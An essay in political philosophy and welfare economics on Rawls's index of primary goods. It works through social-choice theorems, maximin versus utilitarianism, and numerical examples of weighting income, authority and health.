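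Rawls called the utility reading a misunderstanding in a footnote to his discussion of a doctrine he named co-ordinal utilitarianism. According to this doctrine, the only good is the satisfaction of preferences, and we can compare people's satisfaction only co-ordinally, by level. The leximin theorem applies to comparisons of this kind. Rawls himself ranked societies by their lowest level, so his main objection was to treating satisfaction as the one good that everyone shares.

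Following Arrow, Rawls writes a person's overall satisfaction as

w = u(x, y)

Here x describes the person's circumstances, such as income and rights, and y describes everything about the person that affects satisfaction, including abilities, final aims and tastes. When Bo and Cy both have an income of 44, their x is the same, but Cy's love of expensive wine is part of his y, so his utility is 17.6 and Bo's is 44. Because u is the same function for all people, everyone, including Cy, must agree that it would be better to be Bo.

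Arrow bases comparisons of utility between people on what economists call extended sympathy. I imagine having your body, tastes and aims as well as your income, and ask whether I would rather be you in your situation or myself in mine.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm explained how everyone could share one ranking of such combinations. Suppose you like fish and I dislike it. Some cause, perhaps our upbringing or biology, must explain the difference. Kolm includes this cause in the description of what we are ranking, so we rank fish with your upbringing, fish with mine, and so on, instead of just fish and meat. If we do this with every cause of difference, nothing remains that could make our preferences differ. Kolm called this shared ranking a "fundamental preference".

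As Rawls notes, Kolm admitted that this step is tautological and always possible. The step does not show that actual people, with their own aims, would agree about whose life is better. D'Aspremont reports a related doubt from the economist Elisha Pazner, who thought there were limits to how well we can imagine ourselves in other people's positions. If people's extended rankings differ, we have to combine them, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Pazner showed that reasonable conditions would then make one observer a dictator over everyone's judgements of who is better off.

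Arrow was uneasy about the shared function. He worried, in a passage Rawls quotes, that reducing a person to a list of qualities "is denying his individuality in a deep sense". Rawls agreed there was a problem, because he thought only people without firm commitments could accept such a ranking.

Rawls's alternative is the function

g = f(x, p̄)

where g is the index, x lists a person's primary goods, and p̄ describes what all citizens have in common as free and equal members of society. Since p̄ is the same for everyone, Bo and Cy have the same index whenever they have the same goods. Arrow's function u is also the same for everyone, but it takes people's differences into account, while f leaves them out.

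Rawls describes co-ordinal utilitarianism loosely. He calls its principle the maximisation of co-ordinal utility and later mentions producing the greatest sum of well-being, but if only levels are comparable, a sum has no definite meaning. In a footnote he assumes "for simplicity" that the two ideas are consistent. This looseness does not affect his objection to the shared preference, but it obscures how close the doctrine is to utility maximin. A co-ordinal utilitarian who accepted the axioms of d'Aspremont and Gevers would have to adopt leximin.

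### Rereading the axioms with an index

Rawls said economists could keep using their formal results if the index of primary goods has the properties those results require. We can test this for the simplest form of the difference principle by letting each person's number stand for income and checking whether the assumptions still hold.

Unrestricted domain originally covered every way people might feel about the options. People's feelings do not affect their incomes, so when incomes replace utilities, each option has one fixed list of numbers. D'Aspremont describes a version of the framework, developed by Kevin Roberts and others, that works with only one set of utilities if the options are varied enough to produce every possible list. The two-person proof still works even though incomes cannot be negative, because w always lies between numbers already in use.

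This version replaces independence with a neutrality condition, which requires two comparisons to have the same result if they involve the same incomes. The condition is more acceptable for incomes than for utilities. The tax and the motorcycle accident no longer have the same numbers, because the tax transfers income to the poor person while the accident gives the pedestrian only pleasure. The difference principle also compares only arrangements that already secure the basic liberties and fair opportunity, so it can disregard these without putting them at risk. Anonymity isn't a problem either, because Rawls compares the lowest positions regardless of who occupies them.

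Strong Pareto changes its meaning more when it is stated in incomes instead of utilities. In utilities, it requires us to favour a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off by their own standards. The income version requires us to favour a change that gives some people more income and nobody less, even if everyone would prefer slightly lower incomes and much cleaner air. Someone who accepts the Pareto principle out of respect for people's preferences therefore has no such reason to accept the income version.

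The equity axiom is easier to question when it is applied to incomes instead of utilities. If Sen's numbers stand for tens of thousands of pounds, the axiom supports moving from incomes of £100,000 and £10,000 to £30,000 and £20,000, so the richer person loses £70,000 and the poorer one gains £10,000. We can object that the loss is seven times the gain, which we could not do if the numbers were utilities and only their levels were comparable. We may still think that the poorer person's claim should come first, but the theorem assumes this rather than justifying it.

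The version by d'Aspremont and Gevers fares worse, because it requires us to compare only levels. We may express everyone's income in another currency, which multiplies all the numbers by the same amount, but we may not relabel 10 as 4 and leave 1, 2 and 3 unchanged. D'Aspremont presents a theorem about rules that satisfy strong Pareto and separability, are unaffected by multiplying all the numbers in this way, and never change their ranking abruptly when the numbers change slightly. For three or more people, every such rule ranks lists by a generalised mean. With equal weights, it is

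Mᵣ = ((x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

where a lower r gives more weight to small incomes. When r is 0, the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, and as r falls without limit, the mean approaches the smallest income. Two incomes are enough to show how these rules differ:

| Rule | Incomes 3 and 2 | Incomes 10 and 1 | Incomes 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (r = 1) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
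| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 2.45 | 3.16 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | 2.4 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| Smallest income | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean makes the distinction Sen wanted. It ranks 3 and 2 above 4 and 1 but below 10 and 1, so under this rule the richer person should give up 1 unit to help the poorer one, but not 7. The harmonic mean ranks 3 and 2 highest, as maximin does, but that ranking would change if the richer person's loss were large enough and the poorer person's gain small enough. Someone who wants to favour the poor can choose from a range of rules, and the axioms no longer single out maximin.

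Blackorby and Bossert report a similar result for utilities whose levels and gains can both be compared between people. For three or more people, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a minimal concern for equality leave only leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian ranking whenever the totals differ. Requiring continuity then excludes leximin, because a tiny change in one person's utility can reverse its ranking. Leximin ranks (1, 10) above (1, 5), for instance, but reverses that ranking if the 1 in the second list rises by any amount.

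Rawls could reply that a general index may have no meaningful units. Citizens might agree that a post with more authority and slightly lower pay is better than another without agreeing how much better. Only levels would then be comparable, and the theorem would still apply. The theorem therefore suits the general index, which Rawls left undefined, better than the income-only index he used. Arrow doubted that the general index was any improvement, because he thought combining several goods would be as difficult in principle as comparing utilities.

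### Two rules called maximin

The name "maximin" caused a separate confusion because it refers to both a criterion of equity and a rule for choice under uncertainty. Rawls (1974) wrote *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* for economists, some of whom had begun to apply the criterion to income tax. In it he warned that the criterion and the rule are "two very different things" and said that his reasons for the criterion would be completely independent of the rule.

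Both apply to a table with one row for each option. In a choice under uncertainty, the columns are possible circumstances, only one of which will occur, and the chooser bears the result. In a problem of distribution, the columns are people, and every result in the chosen row happens to someone. I may accept a small risk of a bad outcome for a likely gain, but this does not show that I may impose the bad outcome on you so that others can gain.

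The original position makes it easy to confuse the maximin rule for uncertainty with the maximin criterion of equity. A party who does not know which person it represents has to treat the people in the table as if they were possible circumstances. If the party then applies the maximin rule, it arrives at the maximin criterion.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) attacked maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. He imagined someone choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of accepting the better job is death. The maximin rule therefore requires staying in New York, however small the risk.

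Harsanyi's example is a convincing objection to maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. It damages the difference principle only to the extent that the case for the principle relies on that rule, and Rawls's argument from reciprocity, for example, does not. To challenge maximin as a criterion of equity, a critic needs a case in which some people lose a great deal so that others can gain a little, as in Sen's comparison of (3, 2) with (10, 1).

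### From average utility to maximin

Harsanyi also used an original position, but derived utilitarianism from it. As d'Aspremont explains, Harsanyi's chooser is equally likely to be any member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. In one example, a person who mildly prefers fish to meat must choose a diet for a society that also includes someone who strongly dislikes fish. Considering both people's tastes, the chooser would apparently favour meat. Given the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, the chooser should maximise average utility.

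The economist William Vickrey had proposed a similar argument in 1945. Rawls objected that it assumes people are neutral towards risk. Arrow replied that the utilities come from people's choices among gambles, so they already reflect any aversion to risk. He then showed that maximising average utility approaches maximin as this aversion increases.

Let Uᵢ be a positive number that represents how good it is to be person i when there is no uncertainty. For any positive number a, −Uᵢ⁻ᵃ puts the positions in the same order, because it rises whenever Uᵢ rises. But its value drops steeply when Uᵢ is low, and a larger a makes the drop steeper, so a chooser with this utility function is more averse to risk. With an equal chance of being anyone, the chooser ranks options by the sum

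V = −(U₁⁻ᵃ + … + Uₙ⁻ᵃ)

Dividing by n to get the average would not change the ranking. Nor does replacing V with

W = (−V)^(−1/a) = (U₁⁻ᵃ + … + Uₙ⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a)

because W rises whenever V does. Now let m be the smallest of the Uᵢ. Taking m outside the brackets gives

W = m × ((m/U₁)ᵃ + … + (m/Uₙ)ᵃ)^(−1/a)

No ratio in the brackets is greater than 1, and the worst-off person's ratio is exactly 1. The sum is therefore between 1 and n, so W is between m × n^(−1/a) and m. As a grows without limit, n^(−1/a) approaches 1 and W approaches m. In the limit, the chooser ranks options by their smallest utility.

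Suppose that entrepreneurs and unskilled workers are equally numerous, and treat each class as one person. One arrangement gives them 30 and 16, and another gives them 50 and 14. When a is 1, W is about 10.4 for the first and 10.9 for the second, so the chooser prefers the second, less equal arrangement. When a is 2, W is 14.1 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so the chooser prefers the first. When a is 10, W is very close to the minimum in each arrangement, 16 in the first and 14 in the second.

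Arrow concluded that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism, not its opposite. This is correct for utility maximin, but it does little to help Rawls. The two rules agree in every case only if aversion to risk is infinite, which Rawls did not want to assume. The result also concerns the smallest utility, which is Cy's when everyone has an income of 44. To apply it to the smallest income, we would have to assume that everyone derives the same utility from the same income.

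Later work still compares the two theories as rules for choosing under uncertainty. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) begins with four rules for decisions under ignorance, in which the chooser has no probabilities for the possible outcomes. Laplace's principle treats all outcomes as equally likely, and Wald's rule is maximin. Savage's rule minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between what the chooser gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. The paper then interprets Harsanyi's utilitarianism as an application of Laplace's principle and contrasts it with the difference principle.

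Suppose one option offers 30 and 16, and a second offers 50 and 14. Laplace's principle favours the second, because its average is 32 rather than 23. Savage's rule also favours the second, because its largest regret is 2 rather than 20. Maximin favours the first, and Hurwicz's rule does so only if the best result has a weight below one eleventh.

These calculations do not depend on what the numbers measure, but the comparison between Harsanyi and Rawls does. If the numbers are incomes, Laplace's principle maximises average income, which is not what Harsanyi proposed. If they are utilities, the maximin rule maximises the lowest utility, which is not what Rawls proposed.

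## Combining several primary goods into one index

Besides income and wealth, Rawls's full index includes the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect. The indexing problem is how to combine these goods into one measure. If one group has less income but more authority than another, we cannot tell from a list of their primary goods which group is worse off. The problem does not arise when one group has less of every good.

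Suppose the members of group A work in cooperatives. They earn 30 each and help to run their workplaces, which gives them 6 units of authority. The members of group B work for private firms, where they earn 40 but mostly follow orders, so they have only 2 units of authority. The simplest index multiplies authority by a weight k and adds the result to income:

Index of A = 30 + 6k

Index of B = 40 + 2k

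The two are equal when 4k = 10, or k = 2.5. A is worse off if a unit of authority is worth less than 2.5 units of income, and B is worse off if it is worth more.

| Weight on authority | Index of A | Index of B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 42 | A |
| 2.5 | 45 | 45 | Neither |
| 4 | 54 | 48 | B |

Suppose the government can afford to raise A's income to 34 or B's to 44, but not both. With a weight of 1, only helping A raises the lowest index, from 36 to 40. With a weight of 4, only helping B raises it, from 48 to 52. Two governments using different weights could therefore adopt opposite policies for the same society, and each could claim to be following the difference principle.

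Using a single weight for authority is a simplification, because authority then counts as much for someone who can barely pay the rent as for someone with money to spare. An index that reflected the difference between these two people would need a different weight at each level of income.

### Rawls's three simplifications

In section 15 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives three reasons for thinking that the problem is smaller than it looks. First, his principles already guarantee equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, so nobody has to weigh these against income. The index can therefore leave out the goods that are hardest to count. Rashid (2017) points out in *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice* that it is difficult to see how we could convert a variety of rights into units. We don't need to convert them if everyone has the same rights.

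This simplification depends on the priority of liberty, which is an extreme judgement about weights, since no amount of income can make up for a loss of liberty. Arrow notes that Rawls defends this priority by claiming that each person would put liberty first, at least above a certain level of wealth. Arrow calls this claim an empirical judgement and adds that, if it is true, a utilitarian who adds up satisfactions will put liberty first too.

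Below that level of wealth, we still have to weigh liberties against other goods. Rawls considers a society that gives men more basic rights than women. He says that the difference principle, in its most general form, could justify this only if it were to the women's advantage and acceptable from their standpoint. If the women had fewer rights but higher incomes, we could not tell whether they had gained without deciding how much the rights were worth. Rawls expects that such inequalities would seldom, if ever, benefit the people with fewer rights, but that judgement also depends partly on how much weight rights are given against other goods.

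Rawls's second simplification is that only the index of the least advantaged group matters. Maximin does not depend on how far everyone else is above the bottom, so we need to know only that entrepreneurs are better off than unskilled workers, not by how much. Rawls thinks this is often easy to establish, because people in favoured positions frequently have more of every unequally distributed good. He assumes that income and wealth correlate closely enough with authority and responsibility to identify the relevant positions.

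Where that assumption holds, we can find the worst-off group without an index. A group C with an income of 15 and 1 unit of authority is worse off than both A and B, whatever positive weight we give to authority. This follows from the dominance principle, the rule that whoever has more of every good is better off. But the dominance principle cannot rank A and B, and in such cases Rawls's simplification is circular. As Rashid objects, Rawls wants to take the weights from the least advantaged group, but we need weights to identify that group.

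The circle can leave us with no answer. Suppose that people in cooperatives (A) care a great deal about authority and would give it a weight of 4, while employees of private firms (B) would give it a weight of 1. B is worse off by A's weight, so we should use B's weight. But A is worse off by B's weight, so we should go back to A's. If we swap the two weights, there are two answers, because each group is now worse off by its own weight and we could consistently use either one.

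Even when we know who is worst off, we may need an index to decide how to help them. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gives an example from welfare policy in *The Indexing Problem Part One*. Radical critics argue that payments to the poor, especially payments in kind, can deprive them of power by making them clients of a bureaucracy. Suppose one policy would raise group C's income from 15 to 18 and leave its authority at 1, while another would raise its authority from 1 to 3 and leave its income at 15. The first is better for C if the weight on authority is below 1.5, and the second is better if it is above. Rawls's second simplification does not help us choose, because both policies are for the same group.

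The third simplification is meant for this case. Rawls asks which combination of goods a representative member of the least advantaged group would rationally prefer, and he admits that answering this relies on intuitive estimates. The procedure assumes that one person with one ranking can represent the group. But a mother who cannot afford winter coats for her children and a tenant who wants to challenge his landlord may rank the two policies differently without either being irrational.

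Wolff concludes that Rawls failed in his aim, stated in the 1971 edition, "to replace moral judgments by those of rational prudence". That phrase does not appear in the same section of the revised edition. By 1982 Rawls had less need of that aim, because he now derived primary goods from citizens' two highest-order interests. These interests are part of a moral conception of the person, so by that standard an index that relies on moral judgement is not a failure.

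In the 1982 essay, Rawls claims that these interests help to specify the relative importance of the goods. This also offers a way out of the circle, because members of A and B have the same highest-order interests as citizens, so it no longer matters which group we ask. But he uses the interests only to explain why liberty comes before opportunity, and opportunity before the difference principle. It is hard to see how we could use an interest in developing a sense of justice to decide whether a unit of authority is worth more than 2.5 units of income.

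### The haemophiliac and the problem of health

Arrow thought Rawls would have to lengthen his list of goods. He imagined a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If she and a healthy neighbour both have $10,000, an index of income counts them as equally well off, although she has only $6,000 left after paying for treatment. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Arrow, Kenneth J*, describe the more general objection that a chronically ill person and a healthy one count as equally well off if they have the same primary goods.

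Rawls could subtract the cost of treatment from a sick person's income. This works fairly well for haemophilia, because it has an effective treatment with a known price. It does not help someone with a painful condition that no treatment relieves, since there is no cost to subtract. Nor can we use it to decide how much to spend on a drug that removes only half the pain.

Arrow argued that, to be consistent, Rawls would have to count health as a primary good. The index would then need a rate of exchange between health and wealth. Some people would give up half their income to be free of pain, while others would rather endure the pain and spend the money on travel. Choosing one rate for everyone raises the same difficulties as choosing one utility function for everyone.

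Adding health also revives Arrow's objection about medical procedures that keep people barely alive at enormous expense. If health has a large enough weight, these patients may have the lowest index in society, and maximin will favour the procedures however much they cost everyone else, as long as nobody becomes worse off than the patients. If the weight is very small, the haemophiliac gains little from health's inclusion. Rawls would need a weight between these extremes, and a weight for each further good, such as the leisure he later considered adding.

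### Is weighting goods as hard as comparing utilities?

Arrow generalised the point. Whenever there is more than one primary good, we face what economists call an index-number problem. For example, if bread becomes more expensive and telephones become cheaper, whether the cost of living has risen depends on how much weight we give to each. Arrow thought that the corresponding problem for primary goods was "in principle as difficult" as comparing people's utilities, which using primary goods had seemed to avoid.

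A utilitarian who adds up satisfactions needs rates of exchange between people. An index of primary goods also needs rates of exchange, but between goods, and far fewer of them. With three goods and a million people, two weights are enough for everyone, whereas putting a million separate utility scales into common units takes 999,999 rates.

As Arrow explains, economists learn about utility from people's choices, which show only how each person ranks the options. No choice of Bo's or Cy's shows which of them is more satisfied. By contrast, we can observe incomes and, less precisely, how much authority goes with a job, but we still have to decide how much each should count. That may be just as difficult, though citizens can argue about it without knowing one another's states of mind.

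Arrow also argued that Rawls gains little by using a single good. If we may judge everyone's position by income alone, a utilitarian may do the same by assuming that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income. Neither Rawls nor the utilitarian would then have to investigate anyone's feelings.

Rawls can resist this comparison. A utilitarian uses income as a sign of satisfaction, so if Cy gets much less satisfaction from it than Bo, that is evidence that the measure is inaccurate. Rawls says that a share of primary goods is not meant to measure psychological well-being. Cy's dissatisfaction therefore does not show that Rawls's measure is inaccurate, though it may lead us to doubt that he is measuring the right thing.

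Arrow conceded that Rawls's maximin has one advantage over utilitarianism, which is that it requires only comparisons of levels. But this advantage shrinks once we take chances into account. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Rawls assesses someone's situation by the expected value of the index over a lifetime, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose people born into one class have an equal chance of a lifetime index of 4 or 100, while those born into another are certain of 49. The first class has the higher expected value, 52, so the second is worst off. But if only the order of the numbers matters, we may replace them with their square roots. The first class then has an equal chance of 2 or 10, for an expected value of 6, while the second is certain of 7, so the first class is now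 the worst off.

To calculate expected values, Rawls needs an index in which the gaps between numbers are meaningful. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who defends Rawls, accepts a requirement of this kind. In a passage quoted in *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020), he says that the difference principle requires "a complete interval ranking". Rawls could use an index that only ranks people if he compared the middle member of each class instead of the class average, but he would then have to ignore what happens to the unluckiest members.

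### Indexes that only rank

The economist Charles Plott published an impossibility result for Rawls's theory in 1978. In 1988, the economist Douglas Blair used social choice theory to work out which ordinal indexes, which only rank combinations of goods, are consistent with Rawls's analysis. He found that the only consistent ones are very simple and unattractive, because they give different goods radically unequal roles.

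Arrow's theorem about voting helps to explain how such a result can arise. Income ranks the groups one way and authority ranks them another, just as two voters might rank candidates differently, and the index has to turn these rankings into one. Suppose there are only two goods and we make three assumptions:

1. The index ranks every possible pair of combinations, consistently.
2. It follows the dominance principle.
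3. It uses only the order of the amounts of each good, so it gives the same ranking if we relabel 6 and 2 units of authority as 60 and 1, or incomes of 40 and 30 as 1,000 and 20.

Suppose the index ranks group A, with an income of 30 and authority of 6, above group B, with 40 and 2. For any other pair in which one group has more income and the other has more authority, we can relabel A's and B's numbers to match theirs without changing the order of the amounts of either good. The index must therefore favour the group with more authority in every such pair, even if that group has an income of 20 and the other has 1,000. By the same argument, if the index ranks B above A, it must always favour the group with more income.

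The index cannot rank two groups as equal whenever one has more income and the other has more authority. If it did, A would be equal to B. A would also be equal to a third group with an income of 50 and authority of 3, which has more income than A but less authority. B would then be equal to the third group, but the dominance principle requires the third group to rank higher because it has more of both goods. So one of the two goods always decides the ranking, and the other can at most break ties.

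Rawls has no reason to accept the third assumption for income, which has units. But units of income alone do not make a weight meaningful. If we still know only the order of people's authority, we may relabel 6 as 2.1. An index that ranks A above B must then also rank above B a group with an income of 30 and barely more authority than B. The index could still divide incomes into bands, rank people by band and use authority only within each band. But it could not treat a unit of authority as equal to 2.5 units of income, because authority would have no units.

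A better reply for Rawls is that we do not have to measure each good separately before combining them. Someone looking for work can compare a job that pays 40 with one that pays 30 and gives her more authority, and she can say how much extra pay would make up for having less authority, without first needing a unit of authority. Economists describe a shopper's choices between baskets of food in the same way. Rawls's third simplification requires comparisons of whole combinations, so an argument that uses only the order of each good does not apply to his index.

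But this ranking reflects someone's judgement, and Rawls has to explain why it should apply to people who would rank the jobs differently. According to Rashid, Arneson thinks the weights can come only from claims to know what is good for people or from people's own valuations, and Rawls has reasons to avoid both.

Rawls sometimes accepts radically unequal roles for different primary goods. He puts liberty before income without exception, and when he counts only income and wealth, he in effect gives authority a weight of zero. But he cannot easily accept a general index in which the smallest gain in authority outweighs any loss of income, or the reverse. If he regards both as things citizens need, he has to allow some trade-offs between them.

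### Doing without a complete ranking

Rawls might not need an index that ranks everyone. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard (1979) argues that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing one. He proposes a version of the difference principle that instead uses a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, the dominance principle ranks group C below A and B but does not rank A and B against each other.

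According to *Measuring justice in machine learning*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks the difference principle needs more than this, because if the goods are too different to combine, it is unclear who is least well off. Her objection is strongest in societies where most groups resemble A and B. If a group like C has less of everything, a partial ordering identifies it as the least well off, though we may still have to choose between more money and more authority for C, as in Wolff's example.

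Citizens don't need to agree on an exact weight to rank more pairs than the dominance principle does. Suppose they disagree about the weight of authority, but all put it between 3 and 5. At 3, A has an index of 48 and B has 46. At 5, A has 60 and B has 50. B is worse off throughout the range, so citizens can agree about who is worse off. If their views ranged from 2 to 3, they could not, because A and B have the same index at 2.5 and A is worse off below it.

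### "A moral and practical problem"

Rawls never worked out a general index. In the 1982 essay, he offers an index of income alone just "to fix ideas", and acknowledges that it leaves an important question open. The choice between democratic socialism and a democracy with private property depends partly on how we weigh authority and the social bases of self-respect against income, so such an index presumably cannot settle it. A and B represent a small part of that choice.

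Rawls expects economists to find an index of primary goods "ad hoc", and he thinks they are partly right, because the index does not belong to theory in their sense. He treats interpersonal comparison as "a moral and practical problem", not as an attempt to estimate a psychological quantity that better science could measure more accurately. On his view, the use of primary goods is a social practice that should help people with different aims reach a workable agreement. The resulting shares need only match everyone's sense of justice closely enough for citizens to go on cooperating willingly.

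This is a good answer to the charge that an index is unscientific, but a less convincing defence of leaving the weights open. Rawls preferred primary goods to utility partly because citizens can check who has more of them. They can check that A has less income than B, but not whether A is worse off overall until they have agreed how to weight income against the other primary goods.

Rawls divides the task of finding the weights into stages. The parties in the original position settle only the general form of the index and certain constraints, such as the priority of the basic liberties. People fill in the details at later stages, when they design a constitution and make laws, as they learn more about their society. Rawls separately suggests that legislators might decide how much to spend on citizens' normal medical needs once they know how common illnesses and accidents are. If this worked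 for haemophilia, Arrow's patient could receive her treatment under a public health scheme, and the index would not need a weight for health on her account.

Rashid reports that in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls applies the difference principle at the legislative stage and accepts that an indexing decision arises there. Rashid objects that this undermines impartiality, because the veil of ignorance no longer hides everything from the people who choose the weights. But Rawls's imagined legislators learn general facts about their society, not their own place in it. A legislator can know that a fifth of workers belong to cooperatives without knowing whether she is one of them. The objection applies better to real legislators, who do know their own place in society.

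Even impartial legislators may fail to agree. If there are only two goods and each legislator has a fixed weight for authority, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, because the legislator with the middle weight is always on the winning side. With three goods, it may not. Suppose three social positions offer these amounts of income, authority and the social bases of self-respect: 3, 2 and 1 in position X, 1, 3 and 2 in position Y, and 2, 1 and 3 in position Z. Three legislators give the goods different weights, which produce the following index numbers:

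| Weights on income, authority and self-respect | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 24 | 19 | 17 |
| 1, 5, 4 | 17 | 24 | 19 |
| 4, 1, 5 | 19 | 17 | 24 |

Two of the three legislators think people in Y are worse off than people in X, two think people in Z are worse off than people in Y, and two think people in X are worse off than people in Z. Majority voting therefore cannot identify a worst-off position. If the legislators averaged their weights instead, all three positions would have an index of 20, and they would have to conclude that nobody is worse off than anyone else, which none of them believes.

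## When an index of goods conflicts with what everyone prefers

Agreement on the weights would not remove every difficulty, because index maximin can favour a state of affairs that everyone likes less. Suppose there are two people, Ida and Jon, each standing for a large group, and two goods, income and authority at work. Ida cares mainly about income, and values a bundle of a units of income and b units of authority at 3a + b. Jon cares mainly about authority, and values the same bundle at a + 3b. They could be in either of two states:

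| State | Ida's income and authority | Jon's income and authority | Value to Ida | Value to Jon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 32 | 32 |
| y | 3 and 11 | 11 and 3 | 20 | 20 |

The values represent only how each person ranks bundles. Ida and Jon both prefer x to y, but we can't infer from the values that the two are equally satisfied.

Index maximin favours y. Ida has more income and more authority in y than Jon has in x, and Jon has more of both in y than Ida has in x. If an index rises with both goods, each person in y therefore scores higher than someone in x, so the lowest score is higher in y. With equal weights, the lowest score is 14 in y and 12 in x. If we count income alone, it is 3 in y and 2 in x.

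Arrow and Blair objected that suitable weights are hard to find, but in this case no choice of weights would help. An index measures how much people in each position have, not whether the mix suits them. State y contains more of both goods overall, 14 units of each instead of 12, but Ida and Jon each get the job the other would like.

### Would they trade?

In y, Ida and Jon would surely want to swap jobs. Ida would then have 11 and 3, and Jon 3 and 11, which is worth 36 to each of them. Both prefer this outcome to x, so a defender of the index could say that y is better after all, because voluntary exchange leads from y to that outcome.

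However, the index gives no reason to allow the swap, because the same two positions exist before and after it, and index maximin disregards who occupies them. Rawls would have to justify it by free choice of occupation, which his theory guarantees separately. Even then, Ida may not be qualified for Jon's job, and people cannot trade some goods at all, such as health and education (Fleurbaey and Trannoy 2003, *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*). Where a swap is impossible, the government must choose between x and y as they are.

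Even the simplest form of the difference principle, which counts only income, can conflict with the Pareto principle. Gibbard proved this in 1979, and Rawls acknowledged it in a note to his 1982 essay. People can spend money on whatever mix of things they like, but the conflict can still arise because prices change, and with them the value of an income to people who buy different things.

Suppose Ida spends everything on coffee and Jon spends everything on tea. Under one trade policy coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, and under another the prices are reversed. Each policy allows two distributions of income, which gives four arrangements:

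| Arrangement | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Ida's income | Jon's income | Coffee Ida can buy | Tea Jon can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The two principles together rank these arrangements in a circle:

1. Arrangement 1 is better than arrangement 2 by the difference principle, because prices are the same and the lowest income is 14 instead of 10.
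2. Arrangement 2 is better than arrangement 3 by the Pareto principle, because Ida gets 10 units of coffee instead of 7 and Jon gets 15 units of tea instead of 14.
3. Arrangement 3 is better than arrangement 4 by the difference principle, again because the lowest income is 14 instead of 10.
4. Arrangement 4 is better than arrangement 1 by the Pareto principle, because Ida gets 15 units of coffee instead of 14 and Jon gets 10 units of tea instead of 7.

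We reached this result without comparing incomes at different prices. Comparing them with a cost-of-living index breaks the circle. A basket of one unit of coffee and one of tea costs 3 under either policy, so by that measure the incomes in the table are already in real terms. Arrangements 1 and 3 are then equally good, and both are better than 2 and 4. But everyone prefers arrangement 2 to 3 and arrangement 4 to 1, so the ranking is consistent only because it violates the Pareto principle twice.

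### Gibbard's proposal and Rawls's answer

Gibbard's own version of the difference principle, in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. This change alone does not restore agreement with the Pareto principle. At fixed prices, someone with an income of 14 can buy everything that someone with 10 can buy, and more, so an ordering of opportunities would presumably rank the larger income higher. The circle depends on no other comparison of incomes.

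The economist Marc Fleurbaey proves a general result of this kind in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006). He describes people's situations first as bundles of goods and then as sets of bundles from which they can choose, and the conflict arises in both cases. He admits that a badly composed set of opportunities may be less bad for someone than a badly composed bundle, because it still leaves some choice. In arrangement 1, Ida and Jon have the same income and face the same prices, so they have the same opportunities. But Jon would rather choose from a set in which tea is cheap, and Fleurbaey sees no reason why people's preferences should not influence the opportunities they get.

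Rawls did not think Gibbard's theorem was a serious problem. In his note he appeals to the balance of reasons for using primary goods and to "the subordinate role of the Pareto principle" in his theory, particularly when that principle has a welfarist interpretation.

Rawls had already subordinated unanimous preference to the basic liberties, which citizens may not trade for income even if they all want to. Many people would take a similar view of a case that Fleurbaey and Trannoy describe. A black market in kidneys shows how much money poor people would accept for one, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt that we would want to use this information to judge people's welfare.

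But nobody's liberty or standing as a citizen depends on whether coffee or tea is cheaper. Rawls's better argument here is that justice needs a public standard. A government that can check people's incomes but does not know who drinks coffee has good reason to compare them by income. Fleurbaey and Trannoy likewise accept comparisons based only on goods when there is no reliable information about preferences, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it.

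This argument is weaker when the preferences are public knowledge, as when every citizen votes for arrangement 2 over arrangement 3 and everyone can check the result. Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, argues that whenever a theory measures advantage by several different means to people's ends, departing from it can generally raise everyone's well-being. He adds that this is a problem for people who care about freedom, autonomy or consent as well as for welfarists. If he is right, Rawls cannot dismiss the objection just by rejecting welfarism.

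The original position seems to support Kaplow. Rawls instructs the parties to do the best they can for the citizens they represent. Since everyone prefers arrangement 2 to arrangement 3, every party has the same reason to favour it, whomever it represents.

The natural exception to the difference principle, for cases where everyone prefers something else, would not get the parties out of the circle. The Pareto principle does not rank arrangements 1 and 2, since Ida prefers the first and Jon the second, and it does not rank 3 and 4 either. The exception would therefore leave both of the difference principle's rankings in place. Fleurbaey and Trannoy find the same result for rules about transfers of goods, whether the Pareto principle or equality comes first. Rawls can fairly say that the parties need a consistent standard and that a single measure of income provides one, but they must then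 sometimes reject what everyone prefers.

### Agreement about goods

Sen suggested that an index might be easier to construct if it drew on what people's rankings have in common. His "intersection approach" counts one bundle as better than another only if it is better by every relevant set of weights. This approach should yield at least the dominance principle, and Sen thought that shared judgements could allow us to rank many more pairs of bundles.

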